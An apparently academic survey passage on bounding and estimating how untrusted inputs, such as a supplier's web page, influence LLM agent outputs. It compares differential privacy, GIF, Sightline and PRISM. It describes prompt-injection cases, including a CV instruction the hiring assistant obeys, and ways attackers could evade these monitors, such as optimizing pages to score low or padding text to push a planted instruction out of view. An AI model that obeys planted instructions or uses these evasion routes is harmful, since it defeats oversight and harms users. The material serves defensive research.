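The formal bound is much weaker than "perfect security", which is how Thareja and colleagues describe the results in the second row. With δ = 0.001, the formula for one group gives a 200-token reply an ε of about 407 when the limit is 1. A limit of 0.001 still gives about 7.3, because the term ln(1 ÷ δ) contributes 6.9. These values of ε and δ would allow a one-in-a-million action to happen about once in 400 runs. A smaller δ does not solve the problem, since a δ of one in a billion would raise that term to 20.7.

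The attack was also fairly simple, with a fixed set of phrases and a test for exact repetition. The results do not include how often the model still answered the questions correctly with the protection in place.

### Which contexts count as neighbours

A value of ε means little until the designer states which pairs of contexts it compares. Differential privacy calls these pairs neighbours.

| Method | How neighbouring contexts differ |
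|---|---|
| The 2011 leakage bound | one person's value replaces another possible value |
| DP-Fusion for documents | one group of words is present, or placeholders of equal length replace it |
| DP-Fusion for planted instructions | one passage is present or absent |
| DP-Prompt | any document replaces the whole document |

A bound for removing a text is weaker than the same bound for replacing it. If any page's effect is within ε of its absence, then two pages s and s′ may differ by twice as much:

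P(y given s) ≤ e^ε × P(y without a page) ≤ e^2ε × P(y given s′)

For integrity, removal is often the right comparison, because the company wants to know how much the page changed what the assistant did. For confidentiality, the comparison is replacement, because the supplier wants to distinguish one price list from another. A removal bound of 3 gives a replacement bound of 6, which raises the factor from 20 to about 400.

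This argument requires the run without the hidden words to be the same whatever those words are. DP-Fusion replaces the hidden words with placeholders of the same length, so that run can still depend on their length. The guarantee therefore does not cover whether a confidential name is short or long.

If a supplier's page reaches the assistant as three passages and the software limits each passage's effect separately, the effects can add up. The designer should therefore treat all text from one supplier as a single protected unit.

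Some methods work best when the secret is one record among many. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes spreading records over many parallel prompts and combining the resulting predictions for each token, so that no single prompt has much effect. This works better for a collection of patient records than for an assistant that must read one supplier's page.

### Estimates that look like bounds

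An earlier metric used the same ratios without enforcing anything. Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, defined the context influence of a passage on a token y as

|ln P(y given the full context) − ln P(y without the passage)|

and added this up over the tokens of a reply. They used it to study summaries and medical answers, and argued that a context leaks more when its content is unlike what the model learned in training.

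Context influence is measured for one context and one reply. The supplier's page may have an influence of 0.2 on today's note, and tomorrow's page may have an influence of 20. The metric can also miss changes in the probabilities of replies that the model did not write. Flemings and colleagues call it a lower-bound estimate of leakage, and explain that a guarantee would require the largest value over every context, passage and possible token to stay below ε.

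### When the task needs the protected text

Alvim and colleagues proved that differential privacy limits usefulness as well as leakage. In the supplier comparison, the assistant has to report something about the supplier's price, and a replacement bound limits how often that report can be right. The table assumes that all possible answers are equally likely beforehand.

| Total ε | Best accuracy on "cheaper or dearer?" | Best chance of reporting one of a million prices |
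|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | about 1 in 900,000 |
| 1 | 73% | about 1 in 370,000 |
| 3 | 95% | about 1 in 50,000 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 99.8% |

With ε = 3, the assistant could usually say which offer is cheaper but could almost never quote the supplier's price. With ε = 20, it could quote the price reliably, but the bound would also allow it to copy an attacker's eight-digit account number in most runs, because the same limit applies to useful and planted facts.

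Ratio bounds therefore suit tasks where the protected text should matter only a little or the answer is very short. A yes-or-no answer can be a single token, so the software can use an entire ε of 3 on that token. If the assistant would approve an advance payment once in 10,000 times without the page, the page could raise this to at most 20 in 10,000.

### Turning a bound into a label

DP-Fusion takes labels as input, including labels for where a passage came from, but it doesn't label its output with ε. The labels in agent systems such as FIDES and LLMbda have no field for ε either. A label with ε would also have to record δ, the protected source, and whether the bound covers removing the source's text or replacing it.

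These labels would be useful in an agent's memory because a later step that reads the sixty-word note, but has no other access to the supplier's page, can't increase the page's influence beyond the note's ε. If the note was written with a total ε of 3, a payment request based on it has the same bound, however long the request is.

Denning's join would not combine the labels correctly, because it does not add their ε values. Two notes that each have an ε of 3 for the same page can have a total of 6 when the assistant reads both. As with a bit budget, the system would need to keep a running total for each source, and the payment tool would have to refuse requests once the total became too large for the requested action.

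## Estimating which inputs influenced a reply

A bound on output probabilities covers every page a supplier could write, but it greatly limits tasks that depend on the page. Attribution methods instead estimate how much each input contributed to a reply the model has already written, so that a system could keep the labels of the inputs that mattered and drop the others. Each method comes with a theorem or a statistical guarantee, and whether a system can rely on the method to assign labels depends on what that guarantee covers.

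### Nudging the input

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures how sensitive a reply is to each passage in the input. Its method, Geometric Information Flow, changes a passage very slightly and calculates how far the model's next-token probabilities move.

In one example, a hiring assistant is instructed to advance only candidates with at least five years of professional experience in Python and machine learning. A candidate with two years of JavaScript experience submits a CV containing a planted instruction to recommend them anyway, at a salary of $200,000, and the assistant obeys. GIF estimates that 82 bits flowed into the recommendation from the planted instruction, 27 bits from the system prompt and 16 bits from the remaining context.

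The calculation has five steps:

1. The model converts each token into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. GIF adds random noise u, with a small variance τ, to the embeddings of one passage.
2. The Jacobian J is a table of how quickly each number in the model's final internal state changes as each number in the embeddings changes. The noise moves that state by about Ju, and the model's output matrix W turns this into a change of WJu in the tokens' scores.
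3. The Fisher information F measures how much a change in the scores alters the probabilities. If p is the list of next-token probabilities, F = diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) is a matrix with p along its diagonal.
4. Multiplying these together gives M = JᵀWᵀFWJ. The larger uᵀMu is, the more the noise u changes the model's prediction.
5. GIF replaces the model with a Gaussian channel, a standard model of a noisy communication line, that has the same sensitivity M. The mutual information between the noise and this channel's output has an exact formula:

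flow = ½ × sum over i of log₂(1 + τλᵢ)

The numbers λᵢ are the eigenvalues of M, which give the sensitivity in each independent direction.

Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "yes" or "no", and noise in a passage matters in only one direction. If one unit of that noise changes the gap between the two scores by 10, then λ = 10² × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25. With τ = 0.01, the flow is ½ × log₂ 1.25 ≈ 0.16 bits.

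The exact calculation needs thousands of passes through a large model for every token, so GIF estimates the sum of the λᵢ from a few random probes. On 150 tokens from agent runs, the input ranking estimated from a single probe had a correlation of 0.957 with the exact ranking. The scores themselves were less reliable, with a relative error of 63% for one probe and 36% for 64.

The main theorem is

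mutual information between the noise and the next token ≤ GIF's figure + an error

where the error shrinks faster than τ as τ approaches zero. Štorek and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, and they point out that this verifies the mathematics under its assumptions, not any deployed model.

The theorem fixes one prompt and covers only small changes to one passage. It doesn't cover even the replacement of a single word, such as a supplier changing "£90" to "£110", because the embeddings of different tokens are too far apart for this to be a small change. The bits also measure information about random noise, and their number depends on τ, so the 82 bits can't be counted against a bit budget.

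Štorek and colleagues say that their analysis is local. They argue that noninterference is too strong a target for agents, because any token may weakly affect any later one.

### How well GIF finds planted text

The evaluation used runs of six open models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, on three benchmarks. AgentDojo and MSB test attacks on agents that use tools, and AgentDAM tests whether browsing agents disclose private information.

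For each action, the researchers counted how many of the highest-scoring tokens belonged to planted instructions or private data. They then measured the AUROC, the chance that a run with a violation scores higher than a run without one. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the six models, with the top 50 tokens counted for each action.

| Method | AgentDojo | MSB | AgentDAM |
|---|---|---|---|
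| GIF | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Gradient of the chosen token only | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Attention screener from RTBAS | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

The plain gradient does almost as well as GIF, so the Fisher information, which the theorem requires, adds little to these results. This comparison can't establish the near-perfect recall (the share of real violations found) that Štorek and colleagues claim for GIF, because it ranks runs without setting a threshold for raising an alarm. The test also relies on information about which tokens are planted or private, which a deployed system often would not have.

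A second experiment is closer to practical use. GIF picked the one to three most influential passages, and a language model used them to judge whether an action broke the policy. The researchers measured F1, which balances missed violations against false alarms, and F2, which gives more weight to misses. Across all models and measures, the judge's scores were 0.97 to 1.22 times those it got when reading the whole run. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, gained 9 to 12% in F1. With three passages, Qwen could match GPT-5.5 on AgentDojo and MSB at less than an eightieth of the cost.

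GIF needs a judge because influence can be legitimate. A candidate's real work experience should affect a hiring recommendation, and a high influence score does not distinguish that experience from a planted instruction.

The scores also transferred between models. Štorek and colleagues used a model with 0.6 billion parameters to analyse AgentDojo runs by two much larger ones, Qwen 3 32B and GPT OSS 120B, which changed F1 by at most 0.7 points. A company could therefore analyse a commercial model whose internals it cannot see, although the researchers tested the transfer on only one benchmark. However, the theorem then bounds the flow into the small model's predictions, not into those of the model that wrote the reply.

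### When the model is sure of its answer

Suppose the user asks whether a supplier is cheaper than the current one. The supplier's page gives a price of £90, the company pays £100, and the assistant answers "yes" with probability 0.999. If the page had said £110, the answer would have been "no". The page therefore decided the answer, but a gradient barely registers it. When there are only two possible answers, the gradient of ln p with respect to the gap between their scores is

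1 − p = 0.001

compared with 0.5 when the model is undecided. A small change to the page hardly moves a probability that is already close to 1. Fisher information shrinks for the same reason. In the earlier yes-or-no example, raising p from 0.5 to 0.999 reduces λ from 25 to about 0.1 and GIF's figure from 0.16 bits to 0.0007.

GIF's theorem still holds here, since small changes to the page reveal almost nothing through the answer, but the page may still have mattered. *Sightline* proves that gradient and Fisher scores can be arbitrarily small even when a larger change to the input reverses the output. In its example, the gradient is about 4 × 10⁻⁸. Confident answers are also common. In one in five of the Qwen3-8B replies that the study examined, the model gave other tokens less than 1% of the probability.

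One of GIF's case studies has this problem. An agent turns a user's private notes into a public Reddit comment that names a neighbour but omits their address. GIF gives the address a score of zero, and Štorek and colleagues treat this as certifying zero flow. But a local score of zero cannot show that the agent would have written the same comment if the address had been different.

Deleting a passage and measuring the change in the reply's probability avoids the confidence problem when the deletion changes the answer. This method fails when the prompt contains the same information twice. If the supplier's price also appears in an email, deleting only one copy leaves the answer unchanged. In *Sightline*'s tests, adding two extra copies of an input reduced the AUROC of single deletions from at least 0.93 to between 0.54 and 0.69.

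### Following attention

Sightline, the tool that the paper describes, looks at attention instead. The theorem behind it starts with a single attention head. Let a be the attention that position t gives to an earlier position s. A small change at s can affect the head's output at t in two ways: it changes the content that t receives from s, and it changes how much attention s attracts. Both effects contain the factor a, so

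effect at t ≤ a × c × size of the change at s

where c depends on the head's weights and its current inputs.

Apart from attention, the operations in a standard transformer treat each position separately, so a passage can influence a reply only through a chain of positions, each attending to the one before. The proof follows these chains through the layers. It multiplies the attention weights and local constants along each chain, then adds up the products.

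The theorem rules out a local effect only when no chain exists, and ordinary attention provides a chain for every input, so the theorem cannot remove labels by itself. *Sightline* shows that treating very small weights as zero is unsafe. In its counterexample, an input's attention score is −20 and a competing position's score is 0, so the input receives about two billionths of the attention. With different content, the input's score would be +20, and it would receive almost all the attention and reverse the output. The tiny weight therefore depends on the input's content, just as what did not happen in Fenton's program depended on the hidden value.

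A passage can also receive strong attention without influencing the reply. Suppose one head gives passage A a weight of 0.6 and passage B a weight of 0.4, while a second head attends only to A and its output cancels A's contribution to the first. Only B then affects the reply, although both heads gave it less attention than A.

These counterexamples may not be typical. In each of the 11,746 cases in which Qwen3-8B used an input, at least eleven heads gave that input 1% or more of their attention. However, an attacker would have a reason to look for unusual cases.

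The theorem also assumes that information moves between positions only through attention. Some newer models include state-space layers, which carry a running memory along the text. An input can make such a layer forget earlier text even if nothing later reads the input itself. *Sightline* tests one such hybrid, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, in which only 4 of the 42 layers use attention.

### What counts as use

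Attention alone cannot prove that an input had no effect, so Sightline learns from examples of inputs that models did and did not use. Its definition of use comes from *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026).

PRISM sorts the ways an input can appear in an output into 25 categories, such as copying, translation, summary and yes-or-no decisions. It counts an input as reaching the output unless all the input's categories are among these four: the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the necessary ability, or refused the request. The analysis is sound, meaning it misses no flow, if every input that does reach the output is labelled with at least one category outside those four.

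Reach includes decisions, so the supplier's page reaches a confident "yes" even when the gradient is tiny. In such cases, reach is therefore a better basis for labels than GIF's score.

For Sightline, three language models labelled each input-output pair, discussed their disagreements and kept the majority answer. Sightline runs a model once over each recorded prompt and reply. For every attention head, it records the average attention to the input, the peak attention, and the input's share of the attention to the prompt. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, which gives 3,456 numbers. A logistic regression combines these into one score. Some of its weights are negative, so it can account for heads that cancel each other.

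### Setting a limit on missed flows

Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns these scores into a rule with a chosen miss rate α:

1. Collect labelled calls from n separate groups of programs, each with at least one input that reached its output.
2. Draw one such input at random from each group.
3. Sort the n scores from lowest to highest, and use the kth lowest as the threshold, where k is α × (n + 1) rounded down.
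4. In new calls, drop the label of any input that scores below the threshold.

With 999 groups and α = 1%, k is 10. If a new group resembles the others, an input drawn from it in the same way is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it falls below the threshold is at most 10 ÷ 1,000 = 1%. With fewer than 99 groups, k is zero and the rule drops no labels.

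This argument holds for any score and doesn't depend on how the model works. With a poor score, the threshold has to be so low that few labels fall below it. The argument does require the groups to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the calibration groups together with the new one would not change their joint probabilities. The 1% is an average over possible calibration sets and calls, not a limit for each document.

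### How many labels calibration removes

*Sightline* tests this on code from 2,103 families of repositories, where a family is a repository and its copies. The code contains 2,842 places where a program calls a language model, with 4,918 pairs of inputs and outputs for each of four models. Real inputs were rarely available, so a language model wrote plausible ones from the surrounding code. The table shows the percentage of spurious flows (inputs that did not reach the output) that each method removed at α = 1%.

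| Method | Qwen3-8B | Granite 4.2 3B | Gemma 4 E2B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 65.6 | 58.5 | 61.6 | 43.9 |
| RTBAS's attention screener | 29.4 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 26.8 |
| GIF, summed over 32 tokens | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 12.1 |

GIF's low figures result from the confidence problem. Many inputs that decided an answer have scores near zero, so the threshold has to be near zero too. Sightline's developers implemented all the other methods themselves, which could have put them at a disadvantage, but they used the same data and calibration for each method. When they calibrated Sightline on a separate collection of programs, it still removed 43.8 to 60.1%.

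These percentages make the benefit look larger than it is, because only 12 to 14% of the inputs were spurious. Out of 100 labels, Sightline would correctly remove about 5 to 9. If its 1% miss rate applied evenly to the other 86 to 88, it would also wrongly remove about one. Roughly one in every seven to twelve removals would then be a mistake. A company that mainly wants fewer approval requests may accept this, but a wrongly removed label could be the one on an attacker's page.

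In two further tests, Sightline detected word-for-word copying more reliably than influence that appeared only with some replacements. For the first, the researchers put unique names, numbers and web addresses into prompts and kept the 476 replies that copied them exactly. Sightline identified the copied input in every case. The second used 84 inputs for which one alternative value left the reply unchanged but another changed it. Sightline found 67 of these (about 80%), while single deletions found 46%.

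### The agent test

The agent test used AgentDojo runs in which a Qwen3-8B agent was under attack. The researchers compared methods on 120 tool calls, with 517 pairs of inputs and calls, and set α at 5%, not 1%. Sightline removed half of the labels that came from inputs with no visible effect on the call, with a miss rate for runs of 3.9%. The closest competing method removed 38% of those labels.

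They also applied an integrity policy like the one in FIDES, and it still blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack after Sightline had removed labels. This is encouraging but limited evidence. Even if the 34 calls were independent, zero failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. The calibration runs also came from AgentDojo, so the test attacks resembled those that helped set the threshold. The test measured how many labels Sightline removed, but not how many more tasks the agent could complete.

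### Inputs outside the guarantees

Each guarantee has a gap that a supplier's page could use.

| Guarantee | What it covers | A page it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| GIF's theorem | small changes to a passage in one prompt | the same page with a different price |
| Sightline's attention theorem | small changes that travel through attention | a page that would attract attention only if it said something else |
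| Sightline's calibration | an average over calls like those in the calibration set | a page that an attacker designed to score low |
| PRISM's soundness claim | outputs that people or models labelled correctly | a page whose influence the labellers overlooked |

Calibration is less reliable against an attacker, who does not draw pages at random. If 1% of influential inputs escape detection in ordinary use, the attacker can look for pages like those, and could test thousands of versions on an open model until one produces the desired advice and gets a low score. *Sightline* shows that one model can analyse another's replies about as accurately as its own. This helps companies that use commercial models, but it may also help an attacker, who can practise on an open model without access to the company's.

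Sightline's developers have two partial replies. When they tested calibration on a different collection of programs, the miss rate stayed near 1%. They also offer a stricter threshold that has a 90% probability of keeping the miss rate within the limit for a particular calibration set. This threshold still removed 33.7 to 58.0% of spurious flows. Both replies address ordinary variation and bad luck, but they don't address someone who searches for failures.

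An average miss rate can also hide higher rates for some replies. In a test with a 5% miss rate overall, Sightline missed about 10% of the flows into Qwen3-8B's most confident replies. The developers address this by setting a separate threshold for each level of confidence. With a target miss rate of 1%, this kept misses below 1% at every level and still removed 42.5 to 61.0% of spurious flows.

### Dependence that leaves no visible trace

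Calibration can only limit the misses that show up in its labels. Reach concerns what is visible in one recorded reply, whereas noninterference also covers replies to other inputs. Xu and colleagues report a system prompt that labellers marked as ignored although it affected the style of the output. They also asked reviewers whether an attacker in full control of an input could get content through to a dangerous operation, such as running code. The reviewers answered yes in 4 of the 30 cases where the input was labelled "Ignored", possibly alongside other labels, so an input that a model ignored in one reply may still matter when somebody else writes it.

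PRISM treats a refusal as a sign that the input did not reach the output. This makes sense for finding attacker content that ends up in code or commands, but it misses inputs that influence a reply by causing a refusal. For example, if a planted warning makes the purchasing assistant refuse an order that the user wanted, the warning has determined what the company does.

Hidden correlations also go undetected. Fairoze and colleagues recovered secret numbers from replies that avoided mentioning them, and a reader would have found no visible use of the secret in those replies. Sightline's labels would probably count such an input as spurious, and the evaluation would then reward the tool for removing the input's label. Some of the 12 to 14% of inputs that count as spurious may therefore have had real effects. This weakens the case for dropping confidentiality labels more than integrity labels,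 because an attacker who wants a payment usually needs a visible result.

Sightline changes only the label and leaves the reply as it is, whereas the methods of Zhong and colleagues and of Siddiqui and colleagues produce the final reply without the excluded documents. If Sightline misses the supplier's influence on "pay in full immediately", those words stay in the note and the payment tool treats them as trusted.

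### How misses add up

One missed flow can remove a label from everything an agent later derives from the reply. If each step misses a flow with probability 1% and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 20 steps is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

If each step has a 1% chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error after 100 steps is about 63%. Without independence, the chance over 20 steps is at most 20 × 1% = 20%. Sightline analyses one call at a time and leaves other software to combine the results. Xu and colleagues leave chains of model calls to future work.

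A stricter threshold would help, but it needs much more data. To keep the total risk over 20 steps at 1%, a designer could set α to 0.05% for each step. The conformal rule would then need at least 1,999 groups of labelled programs before it could drop any label, whereas the main experiment used about 1,000 groups for each calibration. Even with enough data, each step would have to resemble the calibration calls, including steps that read notes from earlier in the same attack.

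### Directing a reviewer's attention

The scores are easier to defend when they don't change labels and only help choose what a person or a second model should examine first. The sixty-word note keeps its label (untrusted, confidential), and the payment tool still blocks a request based on it. The system ranks the note's sources and shows Ann the hidden sentence on the supplier's page that probably led to the advice about advance payment. If the ranking is wrong, Ann sees a less useful passage, but the payment still needs her approval.

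GIF's experiment with a judging model supports this use, since a few selected passages were about as informative as the whole run. In one AgentDojo case, an agent sent an email to an attacker's address but included the wrong text, and the benchmark recorded the attack as unsuccessful, though a reviewer would still want to know about the email. GIF traced 31% of the flow into the address to the planted instruction.

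Estimating influence takes little enough time and money for routine use. Recording attention while Qwen3-8B wrote added about 2% to the generation time. A commercial model that labels each input separately took about 13 seconds and cost about four cents per input.

A ranking could also help someone decide whether to endorse a value. Before the assistant treats a delivery date as trusted, Ann can compare the passages that score highest for the date with the supplier's contract. The endorsement is then based on her comparison, and the system records the endorsement as an exception.

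Reviewers still need access to the passages with low scores, because an attacker could add harmless text that scores high and pushes the planted instruction out of the top three. The screen should list every untrusted source, with the likely ones first, and a low score alone should never be enough to approve an action.
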